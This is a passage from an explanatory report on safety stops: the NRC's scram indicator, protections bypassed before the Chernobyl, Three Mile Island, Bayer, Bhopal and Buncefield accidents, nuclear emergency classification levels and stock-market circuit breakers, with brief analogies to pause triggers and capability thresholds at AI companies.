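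The improvement has continued, though not smoothly. NukeWorker counts 779 scrams from January 2011 to 10 November 2026, with a peak of 69 in 2013. Scrams averaged 41 a year over the last five full years, or about 0.44 per reactor. There were 19 in 2026 up to the last entry. These totals may not exactly match the NRC's official indicator. The agency's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* explains that reports do not always make clear whether the reactor was running or how far staff had planned the shutdown.

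Most trips now start with a fairly harmless fault. Of the 41 initiating events that Johnson and Ma counted for 2022, 34 were general transients, in which the initial fault did not directly affect the heat-removal systems. At pressurised-water reactors, these transients became significantly rarer between 2013 and 2022.

In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026), the NRC's executive director for operations, used the decline in scrams to argue for less inspection. He reported that the yearly average since 2020 was roughly half that of 2000–2004, despite a slight recent rise, and found that plant closures did not explain the difference. He also cited a fall of about 60% in accident precursors, the events and equipment failures that bring a plant closer to core damage. Together with changes already approved, his proposals would cut direct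 inspection hours by 38%. Utilities therefore have more reason than before to keep their scram counts low, whether by preventing scrams or by keeping them out of the count.

### Scrams per 7,000 critical hours

Since 2000 the NRC has scored each reactor on its unplanned scrams, automatic and manual, while the reactor is critical, meaning that its chain reaction is sustaining itself. The formula is

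indicator = scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 ÷ critical hours in those quarters.

Seven thousand hours is about a year of operation at 80% of capacity. Three scrams in 8,000 hours give a score of 2.6, and four give 3.5. A score above 3 turns the indicator from green to white and may bring additional oversight. Above 6, the indicator is yellow, and the NRC must take specific actions. Above 25, it is red, which the agency regards as an unacceptable loss of safety margin.

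The two higher thresholds come from the risk studies described above, but the first comes from past performance. NRC staff took each plant's worst recorded value and chose a number that about 95% of plants had stayed below. The NRC explains that staff preferred this to the mean plus two standard deviations because a few very bad plants would have raised that threshold.

The threshold of 3 has not changed since, although scrams have become much rarer. If scrams occur at random at today's average rate, the indicator for a typical reactor running 8,000 hours a year would turn white by chance about once in 900 years. A threshold that produces so few false alarms also makes the indicator slow to detect decline. If a reactor's scram rate quadrupled, its indicator would turn white in only about one year in ten.

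Tightening the threshold would catch more such plants, but Commissioner Diaz warned from the start against raising standards without a matching gain in protection. His warning appears in the votes collected in the NRC's *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (2000).

### Does counting scrams make operators hesitate?

An operator who sees a problem developing can trip the reactor by hand before it reaches any setpoint. If that trip counts against the plant, the operator has a reason to wait. INPO's president, Zack Pate, raised a version of this worry in September 1989, when he asked the NRC to stop tracking and publishing manual scrams.

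The NRC replied that it already left manual scrams out of its indicator, so as not to create "a hesitancy to scram". It would keep studying them, though, because a manual scram at Salem in 1983 had led investigators to discover the failed trip breakers. It also warned that if the indicator counted only automatic scrams, a plant could improve its score by tripping the reactor by hand just before the automatic system did, and it had seen one possible instance of this. The agency knew of no case in which its indicators had led a utility to act unsafely, but its staff had found plants manipulating other measures for which managers had set goals, such as maintenance backlogs.

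When the NRC designed its current oversight system, it included manual scrams, in which an operator trips the reactor, in its scram indicator. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected in March 2000, less than three weeks before the system started. Chairman Meserve answered that all scrams, manual or automatic, indicate challenges to the safety systems, and that earlier discussions with utilities had not revealed serious concern. Commissioner Diaz wanted the agency to consider why operators tripped reactors as well as how often. The commissioners kept manual scrams in the indicator and asked for a prompt review.

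The NRC's *Changes to the Unplanned Scram* (2000) describes a replacement definition proposed by the industry. Plants would count any unplanned shutdown completed within 15 minutes of the first step to reduce the chain reaction, whatever method the operators used. Twenty-one reactors tried it for six months, and the old and new definitions counted the same eight scrams. But NRC staff then applied the new definition to the 92 scrams of 2000 and found that it would probably have missed 13. They found a simple clarification that would recover six of those, but none that would recover the other seven.

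The NRC kept the existing indicator because the replacement did not resolve the concern that operators might hesitate to trip the reactor by hand, and would probably have made unintended consequences more likely. The replacement would still have counted a manual trip, but not a shutdown that took sixteen minutes.

None of this measured whether operators hesitate to trip a reactor. The trial compared two ways of counting, and nobody records the trips that operators consider but don't make. Operators often trip reactors by hand, as they did in 315 of the 779 cases in NukeWorker's log, but we can't know how many manual trips there would be if they carried no penalty.

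The better argument for the NRC's rule is that an operator gains nothing by waiting if the automatic system is going to trip the reactor anyway, because the scram counts either way. An operator can benefit from waiting only if the trouble might pass without a trip, and the rule could still encourage waiting in those cases. Utilities have felt this pressure in borderline cases. *Archived FAQs* (2007) records a dispute in which the New Jersey utility PSEG argued that one trip should not count because a dropped control rod had already stopped the chain reaction. Its procedure required operators to insert the remaining rods, and tripping the reactor was the cautious way to do it.

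The industry now relies on the indicator it once wanted to replace. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, written for the NEI, Riti (2026) asks the NRC to drop a separate indicator for scrams with complications. Riti argues that the main indicator already covers every unplanned scram, including manual ones, and that inspectors follow up on each of them anyway.

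## Safety trips switched off or overridden at Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and chemical plants

Redundant channels and frequent tests guard against instruments that fail by accident. They do much less against people who switch a trip off, because someone who wants the process to keep running will usually disable every channel at once. Investigators often find after a disaster that staff had disabled some protection beforehand, but that protection would not always have prevented the accident. It would have at Three Mile Island, but at Chernobyl, the best-known case, most of the blocked trips would probably have made no difference, and one of them, if left on, might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner.

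### The blocked trips at Chernobyl

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, staff at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were preparing to test whether a turbine generator, slowing down after its steam was cut off, could power emergency pumps for 40 to 50 seconds. The planners considered this an electrical matter and left it to electrical experts. The test plan specified a reactor power of 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, between a fifth and a third of full power. But the grid dispatcher had kept the plant at half power for nine hours, and when the operators resumed the reduction, power collapsed to 30 megawatts. They raised it to 200 megawatts by withdrawing most of the control rods and decided to run the test at that level.

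That August, Soviet scientists presented their account in Vienna. The safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accepted most of it in the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-1, 1986) and concluded that the operators' errors and violations were the major factors. Western experts had their own motive for accepting this, since they were trying to reassure the public that no such accident could happen in their own countries, according to an article in Nuclear Engineering International.

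The group revised its view in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992). The report reprints the findings of a Soviet commission that compared the operators' actions with the plant's written procedures.

| Protection | 1986 account | 1992 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Staff isolated it to avoid spurious triggering, against safety principles | The chief engineer could authorise this and did; it did not affect the accident |
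| Trip on loss of both turbine generators | Staff blocked it so that they could repeat the test; it "would have saved the reactor" | Procedures required the block at low power; the trip might have destroyed the reactor |
| Trip on low water level in the steam drums | Staff blocked it so that fluctuations would not stop the test | Staff left it at a lower setpoint, where it still worked |
| Protection against low steam pressure | Staff blocked it for the same reason | Staff lowered its setpoint, as the rules allowed; it stopped the turbine, not the reactor |
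| Trips on high power and rapid power growth | Working, but too late | Working; staff had not touched them |

Staff could bypass many of these protections by connecting a jumper wire between accessible terminals. The procedures allowed this in some circumstances but sometimes conflicted. One document required staff to keep the emergency cooling ready whenever the coolant was above 100°C, while another allowed the chief engineer to switch off its automatic start. The IAEA group no longer thought that isolating the emergency cooling was forbidden, but still criticised the plant for running at half power for about eleven hours without it.

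Chernobyl's water-level trip had two setpoints, and operators had to switch between them by hand. The designers had rejected automatic switching because the water level fell to the higher setpoint whenever certain lesser emergency protections operated, which would then have shut the reactor down completely. The Soviet commission thought that engineers could have solved this problem, and that the designers had instead chosen to keep the plant running and left a safety function to the operators.

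### How the shutdown added reactivity

The 1986 claim about the turbine trip assumed that dropping the control rods would stop the reactor. An operator pressed the shutdown button 36 seconds after the test began, but the rods probably made things worse.

Each rod had a neutron absorber with a length of graphite hanging below it. When an operator fully withdrew a rod, the graphite stayed in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. Designers had added the graphite to keep water out of the space the absorber left, because water also absorbs neutrons and would have reduced the effect of withdrawing the rod. When the rod started to fall, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity at the bottom of the core rose. The rod moved at 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite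 took about three seconds to push out all the water below it.

Normally many rods were already partly inserted, so their absorbers would reduce reactivity immediately, but that night almost all of them were fully out. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had also built up in the middle of the core, so the chain reactions in the top and bottom halves ran almost independently. Absorbers entering at the top did little to slow the reaction in the bottom half.

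Steam then made the power rise faster. In this type of reactor, water that boils away stops absorbing neutrons, so more steam means more reactivity. Losing all the water could add reactivity equal to four to five times the delayed neutron fraction, far above the level at which prompt neutrons alone can sustain rapid growth. Soviet calculations from 1986 put the power at 100 times its full value within four seconds of operators pressing the shutdown button, while the rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in.

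Nobody knows for certain what started the surge, or why the operator pressed the button. The Soviet commission blamed the rods for the initial increase. Other analysts thought the rods could not have caused it alone and suggested that the coolant pumps had also faltered. The IAEA group called the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" and argued that the exact answer mattered less than the existence of the defect. Engineers had discovered the defect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief design organisation told other plants that it would limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150 of the reactor's 211, but the restriction never reached the operating procedures. People apparently believed the dangerous conditions would not arise.

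Anyone who relies on an emergency stop, in any field, therefore has to check that stopping is safe in the conditions in which they would use it. The Soviet commission found that operators could have reached a similar state without breaking the rules. If an automatic system had reduced the reactor from full power, any attempt to shut it down about an hour later, automatic or manual, might have caused the same accident.

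### The limit that had no trip

The most important limit the operators broke, the operating reactivity margin, had no trip. The margin is roughly the amount of absorber still in the core, measured in control rods, and the procedures required an immediate shutdown if it fell to 15. In 1986 the IAEA group faulted the operators for starting the test after a computer printout showed about half the permitted minimum. By 1992 it thought they probably did not know the value during the critical part of the test. The computer was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin. Operators understood the limit as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

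A trip at 15 rods might well have prevented the accident. According to plant records, the margin had fallen to that level by about seven on the morning before, when the reactor was near half power, and a shutdown then would have cancelled the night's test. But that morning's calculation was unreliable because it left out 12 rods. The trip would have been dangerous if the margin had first reached 15 at very low power, because it would have dropped the rods into a core in the same kind of state as in the accident. The setpoint would have needed to be higher, and after the accident Soviet authorities raised the shutdown limit to 30 rods.

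In its revised account, the IAEA group still considered the operators' actions badly judged, and it criticized them most harshly for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test, thought that even this account contained errors. In Nuclear Engineering International, he rejected the idea that high coolant flow had brought the water at the bottom of the core close to boiling.

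### Overriding the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the reactor tripped as it should have. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor coolant rose, and eight seconds later the control rods dropped and ended the chain reaction. The fuel still gave off decay heat, which the coolant had to carry away.

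A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the electric signal holding the valve open stopped. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it leaked coolant for two hours and 22 minutes. Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started two emergency pumps, which injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. A few minutes later the operators switched one pump off and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

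The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely with water, and its gauge was rising. The pressurizer is a tank above the reactor's piping that normally holds a cushion of steam to control the pressure. According to the NRC, no instrument showed whether water covered the core, and staff assumed that it did if the pressurizer level was high. But steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the pressurizer, so the gauge rose while the reactor was losing coolant. *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, puts the loss at more than 800 gallons a minute at one stage, with only 50 coming in.

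If the operators at Three Mile Island had left the emergency cooling pumps alone, the core would have stayed covered even with the valve stuck open. Instead, much of the core overheated and was ruined.

The operators had other signs of the leak, but each had an innocent explanation. The drain pipe behind the valve was hot, and one emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor was used to readings close to 200°F, so he gave little weight to temperatures that reached 285°F. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Managers did not declare an emergency until almost three hours after the accident began.

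The staff also lost their backup feedwater for eight minutes because two valves that should have been open were closed. Someone may have forgotten to reopen them after a test two days earlier. Each valve had a warning light, but a maintenance tag covered one light and nobody noticed the other. Opening the valves sooner would not have significantly changed the damage, but it would have removed one distraction.

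In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also interrupted emergency injection after a relief valve stuck open, though without serious consequences. Five months later, Dunn (1978), a manager at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, warned a colleague in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* that operators had to keep the full flow running until it could make up for the reactor's heat. Neither the company nor the NRC passed the warning on to the utilities before the accident.

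### Bayer CropScience, Bhopal and Buncefield

In chemical plants, an interlock blocks a step until certain conditions hold. At Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, one interlock kept waste containing the insecticide methomyl out of a treatment vessel until staff had filled the vessel with clean solvent and heated it to a minimum temperature. Methomyl gives off heat as it breaks down, and too much of it in the vessel can cause a runaway reaction.

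On 28 August 2008, staff restarting the unit overrode this interlock, and the vessel exploded. Two workers died and eight were injured, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011). Operators routinely bypassed the interlock at start-up because the heater struggled to warm the solvent. The unit had been shut down for a long time, and Safety News Alert's *Pressure on production factored into fatal explosion* reports that staff restarted it before finishing the equipment checks, the safety review and the calibration of a new control computer. The override was a principal cause of the accident. The interlock would probably have prevented it, because staff could not have added the waste until they had dealt with the heater.

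According to EHS Today's *CSB*, the monitors for methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas that the plant used, were also out of service that night, and Bayer's emergency staff assumed they were working. The monitors could not have stopped the explosion, but the mistaken belief that they were working could have misled everyone about whether the gas was escaping.

Methyl isocyanate was also the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, after water got into a storage tank at a Union Carbide plant. Managers had shut down the tank's refrigeration months earlier, when the plant was losing money. Without refrigeration, the tank was normally warmer than its high-temperature alarm setting, so the alarm could not warn of a further rise. Workers had disconnected the flare, which should have burned escaping gas, and were waiting for a replacement pipe. The scrubber, which should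 have neutralised the gas, was on standby. Both were probably too small for a release of that size anyway. The loss of refrigeration was more serious, because cooling would have slowed the reaction and given the staff more time.

At the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, a safety switch was left disabled by mistake. In December 2005 the gauge on a petrol tank stuck while the tank was filling, as it had repeatedly in the preceding months. The ordinary alarms relied on the same gauge, so they did not sound. A separate switch should have cut off the flow when the tank was nearly full, which would have prevented the accident. But the switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and the depot's staff did not know what the padlock was for and had not fitted one. The switch had not worked since its last test. Petrol overflowed and exploded, injuring more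 than 40 people.

### Why people switch protections off

Stopping interrupts work immediately, while the accident it prevents is only a possibility. A trip at Chernobyl would have ended a test that had failed on earlier attempts, and Bayer wanted its pesticide unit back in production. In both cases, the people deciding whether to leave the protections on were also responsible for completing the test or restarting the unit.

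False alarms make people more willing to disable safety systems. Staff isolated Chernobyl's emergency cooling to avoid a spurious start, and the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig inhibited an alarm partly so that false alerts would not wake people. At Three Mile Island, the staff left the drain pipe warning on but had learned to ignore it because of a small, persistent leak.

A bypass can also stay in use after the original reason for it is gone. Bayer's operators began using one because a heater was weak, and it became routine. Repairing the heater would have made the bypass unnecessary, but the repair was much less urgent while the bypass was available.

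These bypasses are more dangerous than their duration suggests, because people tend to use them during start-ups, tests and repairs, when the process is least predictable. Suppose an interlock works 99% of the time when switched on, and staff bypass it for 5% of the year. If dangerous conditions arose evenly through the year, the interlock would fail in about 6% of them. If half of them arose during the bypass, it would fail in just over 50%. A plant could not detect this difference if it recorded only the total time in bypass.

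### Rules for bypassing and overriding

Three weeks after Three Mile Island, the NRC issued *Bulletin 79-06A*, which required the owners of certain reactors to check that their procedures and training kept operators from overriding automatic safety systems unless leaving them on would make the plant unsafe, for example by threatening the reactor vessel. The NRC later added the same rule to its action plan for the industry. The rule leaves the final decision with the operator, but an operator who sees a rising gauge reading now needs a reason to believe that continuing to inject cooling water is dangerous.

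Soviet authorities went further in restricting operators. They told the IAEA group that they had prohibited staff from bypassing the emergency protection while a reactor was at power, and that any bypass now required two keys, whereas one person could previously do it with a jumper wire. They also redesigned the rods, cut the time needed to insert them from 18 seconds to 12, and added a separate set of 24 fast rods that acted within 2.5 seconds. Representatives of the reactor's scientific managers conceded that written instructions could not keep a reactor safe, and that it had to shut down automatically when it passed certain limits.

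Other rules limit how long a protection may be off. If a protection channel fails at an American reactor, the licence gives staff a set number of hours to repair it or put it in the tripped state. If they do neither in time, they must reduce power or shut down. In process plants, the international standard IEC 61511 requires owners to set a maximum time for each bypass, decide beforehand what will protect the plant in the meantime, and lock the bypass switch with a key or password. Many companies also log each bypass and review the list at every shift change, so that staff do not come to treat a temporary bypass as normal.

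The next shift must also be able to see when a protection is off. Since the early 1970s, an American design standard for reactors has called for a continuous control-room indication whenever someone bypasses part of the protection system. This would have helped at Bayer, where the emergency staff relied on gas monitors that were not running. But an indicator is only useful if people can see it, as the maintenance tag at Three Mile Island showed, and if it measures the right thing. A light on Buncefield's switch would have needed to detect the position of the test lever, which nobody on site knew was important.

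Independent approval is harder to arrange. Chernobyl's chief engineer authorised isolating the emergency cooling, but he was also responsible for getting the test done. An AI company would have the same weakness if its chief executive could waive its pause trigger. The approver needs to have nothing to lose from a delay and enough technical knowledge to recognise a bad reason for a bypass. Even then, an approver can judge only the bypasses that someone requests. At Chernobyl, an independent engineer could reasonably have approved blocking the turbine trip, since the procedures required it, and could not have learned from those procedures that the emergency shutdown itself was unsafe.

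## Graded emergency levels at nuclear plants

A reactor's core can be damaged even after the reactor trips correctly, as happened at Three Mile Island, so people outside the plant need a warning other than the trip. American plants give it by declaring one of four emergency classes. Staff compare what they observe with a written list, and the class they declare determines whom they must notify and what those people must then do.

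### The four classes

The table takes its definitions from the NRC's *Emergency Classification* and its dose thresholds from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 99-01 Revision 7 Change Summary* (2024), which describes the latest edition of the industry's manual.

| Class | Condition of the plant | Dose threshold off site | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may be slipping, or there is a security threat | None | Notify the authorities; get plant staff ready |
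| Alert | Safety has slipped substantially, or could | 10 millirem | Call in the plant's full emergency organisation |
| Site area emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will | 100 millirem | Staff the emergency centres; send out radiation monitoring teams; put evacuation workers at their posts |
| General emergency | Serious core damage has begun or soon will, and radioactive material could escape | 1,000 millirem | Start the protective actions planned for the public, such as evacuation |

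The top figure is the lowest dose at which the Environmental Protection Agency recommends early action to protect the public. An average American receives about that much radiation in a year and a half. A plant can reach any of the classes without releasing any radioactive material, because most of the list concerns the condition of the reactor. The public doesn't need to do anything during an unusual event or an alert, according to *Nuclear Emergency Classification Levels*, a guide from Louisiana's emergency office (GOHSEP).

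Declaring an emergency does not shut down the reactor. Federal design criteria in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, require a protection system that acts automatically, and the plant's licence also requires staff to shut down for certain faults. The eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* treats a trip by itself as a non-emergency event that the plant must report within four hours. American reactors declared seven unusual events in 2020, a small fraction of the number of trips they have in a typical year. Plants can also declare an emergency while shut down for refuelling, since the fuel still needs cooling.

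### Emergency action levels

An emergency action level is a threshold, set in advance for a particular plant, that staff can observe directly. Once the plant meets it, staff must declare the corresponding emergency class. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), the sixth revision of NEI 99-01, distinguishes the action level from the "initiating condition" it is meant to detect. For example, a loss of reactor coolant is an initiating condition, and a water level below a stated mark on a particular gauge is an action level. Each plant enters its own numbers in a common template, so that two plants with the same problem should declare the same class.

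Some action levels are events, such as an earthquake or an attack on the site. Many are instrument readings. The instruments don't have to meet the standards for trip channels, but staff must confirm a reading before acting on it, for example by checking a related instrument or going to look. The manual also tells plants not to use "off-scale low" as a threshold, because a broken gauge might give the same reading.

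No list can cover every situation, so the emergency director, who runs the response, may also declare a class because the situation fits its general definition. A director who thinks the plant is about to cross a threshold should declare as if it already had. Planned work that meets an action level needs no declaration if it goes to plan and stays within the licence. The test at Chernobyl would have lost this exemption when staff departed from the planned power level.

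### Counting the barriers

The manual gives thresholds for the "potential loss" and the "loss" of each of three barriers to radioactive material: the fuel cladding, the boundary of the coolant system, and the containment building. Under the 2024 revision, the coolant boundary in a pressurised-water reactor is potentially lost when a leak that staff cannot isolate requires the emergency cooling to start, and lost when the coolant reaches its boiling point. One threshold for loss of the cladding is enough radioactivity in the coolant to indicate that about 2% of the cladding has failed.

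The loss or potential loss of either the cladding or the coolant boundary triggers an alert. The loss or potential loss of any two of the three barriers triggers a site area emergency. A general emergency requires the loss of two barriers and at least the potential loss of the third.

A problem with the containment alone does not trigger an alert under these rules, presumably because the containment has little to hold in while the coolant system and fuel are intact. Once the core is badly damaged, though, the Nuclear Energy Institute does not accept an intact containment as sufficient reason not to declare a general emergency, because too much is uncertain about how a containment would perform in a severe accident.

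Except under the barrier rules, staff do not combine faults to reach a higher emergency class. They declare the highest class that any one action level requires, so two separate alerts are still an alert. This keeps the decision simple, but a plant with several moderate problems at once gets a higher class only if the problems affect more than one barrier, meet another action level or lead the emergency director to judge that a higher class is warranted.

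### One event from first reading to general emergency

According to the NRC, plant staff have 15 minutes to classify an event once the indications are available to them, and another 15 minutes after declaring it to notify the state and county. They must then notify the NRC immediately, and no later than an hour after the declaration. If the action level depends on a calculation or a laboratory analysis, the 15 minutes for classification start when the result arrives.

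Suppose a storm cuts a plant's connection to the grid at 10:00. The reactor trips, and two diesel generators start to run the safety equipment. The times below are invented, but the classes follow the 2024 revision.

| Time | What happens | Latest declaration | State knows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | All outside power fails | Unusual event, 10:15 | 10:30 |
| 11:00 | One diesel fails, leaving a single source of power | Alert, 11:15 | 11:30 |
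| 12:00 | The other diesel fails | Site area emergency, 12:15 | 12:30 |
| 16:00 | Instruments show that the core is not getting enough cooling | General emergency, 16:15 | 16:30 |

The first three conditions count only if they last 15 minutes. That period runs at the same time as the 15 minutes for classification, so staff have 15 minutes in total, and they should declare sooner if they can see that power won't return in time. They can also skip a class. If the plant's batteries failed along with the second diesel, it would go straight to a general emergency at 12:15.

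Under the 2012 edition, staff would also have declared a general emergency once they thought power was unlikely to return within the time the plant could cope without it. In this example, they might have reached that conclusion by 12:15. The 2024 revision dropped this test because federal rules now require plants to have extra means of getting through a long blackout. State officials are now less likely to evacuate people for a blackout that the plant survives, and evacuations can hurt people. But if the extra equipment failed too, officials would have lost up to four hours in which to move people.

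### From Three Mile Island to the 2024 revision

According to *Task 5 Chronology* (Bernero, 1979), compiled by NRC investigators, the Three Mile Island accident began at 4:00 a.m. and the plant declared a site emergency at 6:50. It notified the state's emergency agency at 7:02 and declared a general emergency at 7:24. The plant began trying to reach the NRC's regional office at 7:10, but the duty officer and the deputy director were still on their way to work, and the office did not open its switchboard until 7:45.

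Those calls reached the state 12 minutes after the first declaration and the NRC 55 minutes after it, both within today's limits. Nearly all the delay came in the 170 minutes before anyone declared an emergency. The plant needed a threshold that staff would recognise early and that obliged them to declare. More emergency classes would not have helped, since it already had site emergency and general emergency.

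The current barrier thresholds would probably have required an alert within minutes. Coolant was boiling into steam in the reactor, and reaching the boiling point now counts by itself as losing the coolant boundary. The operators would not have had to work out that a valve was stuck open, but they would still have had to compare the coolant's temperature with its pressure, and they misread several other signs that morning.

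In June 1979 the NRC began a formal review of emergency planning. The NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) traces the guidance that followed. The agency issued its first guidance on action levels in 1979, and in November 1980 it published fuller criteria with the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The criteria listed initiating conditions and let each plant choose the instrument readings. Since 1992 the industry has written the detailed method and the NRC has endorsed it. The 2008 edition of NEI 99-01 formalised the treatment of armed attacks, and the 2012 edition added water levels in spent fuel pools after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

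The NRC endorsed the 2024 edition in September 2025. The following June, Young (2026), writing for the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked in *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question* how that edition's failed-shutdown condition applies to boiling-water reactors.

### Trimming the list

After the accident, regulators also had to deal with too many reports. In February 1980 the NRC ordered plants to report twelve kinds of significant event promptly, and put the rule into force before asking for comments. Many commenters found it vague or too broad, and the agency rewrote it in 1983. Plants have continued to make a small number of unnecessary declarations. Two of the seven unusual events declared in 2020 were at plants not using the 2012 edition, which probably would not have required either declaration.

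The 2024 revision removed seven initiating conditions for an unusual event and moved three others down from alert to unusual event. A tornado strike on the site, for instance, no longer counts unless it damages something important. The Nuclear Energy Institute generally asked whether the plant needed its emergency plan to deal with the problem. For a small coolant leak, it reasoned that the ordinary staff, following the licence rules, would respond the same way without a declaration.

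This is a sensible test, because people learn to ignore a level that changes nobody's behaviour. But declaring an emergency burdens the plants, and their trade association wrote the revision. The lowest class also exists partly to catch the precursors of worse events, which often look harmless. One of the deleted conditions was a reactor failing to trip, then tripping on a second attempt from the control room. This happened in the 1983 scram that exposed Salem's faulty breakers. A plant would still have to report such an event to the NRC within four hours, but it would not have to call the state.

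Other changes dealt with thresholds that staff could not judge reliably. One depended on samples of liquid waste, which a laboratory might need hours to analyse. Another relied on a radiation monitor in the containment, which can pick up radiation from nearby pipes when nothing is leaking. For pressurised-water reactors, the revision now counts that monitor's reading as loss of the coolant boundary only if there is also an uncontrolled fall in the pressurizer level. As with voting between channels, requiring two signs reduces false alarms but makes a miss more likely. At Three Mile Island the pressurizer level rose while the reactor was losing coolant, so the leak would not have met this threshold, though it would have met the boiling-point threshold.

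### Several levels or one threshold

If the general emergency were the only level, state officials in the blackout example would first hear of the problem at 16:30, when they might already need to evacuate people. With four levels, they hear six hours earlier, and by the afternoon the emergency centres are staffed and the monitoring teams are out. The early warnings can come at low readings because responding to them takes little effort.

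The same arrangement would help the imaginary laboratory that has to choose between stopping training runs at a score of 70 and at 85. If it reviewed runs at 70 and stopped them only at 85, it would stop 10 harmless runs instead of 50. Reviewers would examine the 43 runs that scored between 70 and 85, three of them dangerous. The review would make the laboratory safer only if it found those three and someone was then required to stop them.

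Graded levels also give people something to practise. Plants must hold regular emergency exercises, and in the first round of drills for armed attacks, overlapping triggers for a general emergency confused decision-makers. The NRC agreed that plants could drop one of the triggers, and the 2024 revision removed it. A company or regulator that waited for a single catastrophic threshold would have fewer chances to find such mistakes.

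However, every extra level adds a boundary that people can argue about and another point at which they can wait for better information. At nuclear plants, the 15-minute limit and the written duties for each class reduce both the arguing and the waiting. Health agencies' epidemic stages and the capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies need equally definite duties to do more than describe the situation.

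Emergency levels give useful warning only when the danger grows slowly compared with how quickly people can respond. The dose thresholds for an alert, a site area emergency and a general emergency are each ten times the one before, or about 3.3 doublings apart. If the expected dose doubled every hour, staff would have about three hours and twenty minutes between one class and the next. If it doubled every five minutes, they would have about 17 minutes, and the dose could cross the second threshold before they had to notify the state about the first. Staff may declare a higher class as soon as they see it coming, but at that speed the lower classes would have given them very little extra time.

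## Trading halts in the United States and China

Stock exchanges also use graded levels, but theirs trigger a stop automatically. When a share index has fallen by a set percentage since the previous day's close, an exchange rule called a circuit breaker halts trading, for some minutes at the first level and for the rest of the day at the last. Traders know the levels and can act as the index approaches them, so the choice of threshold may affect share prices. In a reactor, the choice of setpoint doesn't affect coolant pressure.

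### The 1987 crash and the case for a pause

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. Its largest one-day fall in the crash of 1929 was 12.8%. President Reagan gave a task force under Nicholas Brady two months to investigate. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) found that selling had led to more selling. Bad trade figures and a tax proposal started the decline. Some institutions sold almost regardless of price because they were using "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling more as prices fell. Other investors saw this coming and sold first. Over four trading days American shares lost about $1 trillion, though only 3% of them changed hands.

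By the next day the trouble had reached the payment system. Some clearing houses, which collect and pass on what traders owe one another, paid late. Rumours spread that firms would fail, lenders became reluctant to lend, and the Federal Reserve had to supply money. The task force blamed the complexity of the payment arrangements rather than any real insolvency.

This history shaped its case for circuit breakers. A pause would give firms time to settle up and check that everyone was solvent, and give exchanges time to publicise how far sellers outnumbered buyers, which might attract bargain hunters. The rule could help even if it never halted trading, because large investors would know they could not count on selling huge amounts quickly and might give up strategies that depended on it.

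The task force accepted that a halt could trap people who wanted to sell, but argued that trading would stop anyway. In October 1987 order systems had clogged, telephone lines had jammed and some dealers had stopped responding, and the task force thought a planned halt was better than an unplanned one. It also thought a halt had to cover shares, options and futures (contracts whose value follows the index) together. When the New York Stock Exchange's order system failed, traders could no longer profit by buying cheap futures and selling the matching shares. The futures lost buyers, and their fall pushed share prices down further.

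The task force argued for circuit breakers without specifying how far prices should fall before trading stopped. Reactor engineers can set a trip point by simulating an accident and working back from the damage, but nobody could calculate how far prices would have to fall before a market ran out of buyers. Gould (1988), a Treasury official, warned in testimony that June that narrow limits would defeat their purpose by halting trading often.

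### Fixed points and the halts of October 1997

The exchanges set their first thresholds in October 1988, with the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market's regulator. The table follows the history in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges' own review. The percentages in brackets are what the figures equalled when the exchanges chose them.

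| Year | Index | Fall that halts trading | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow | 250 points (12%); 400 points (19%) | 1 hour; 2 hours |
| 1996 | Dow | Unchanged | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| 1997 | Dow | 350 points (5.4%); 550 points (8.5%) | Unchanged |
| 1998 | Dow | 10%; 20%; 30% | Up to 1 hour; up to 2 hours; rest of the day |
| 2012 | S&P 500 | 7%; 13%; 20% | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; rest of the day |

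A threshold set in points becomes a smaller percentage fall as the index rises. By January 1997 the Dow had roughly tripled, and 250 points, once a 12% fall, was less than 4%. The exchanges raised the thresholds that month, but in percentage terms the new ones were still less than half the original ones.

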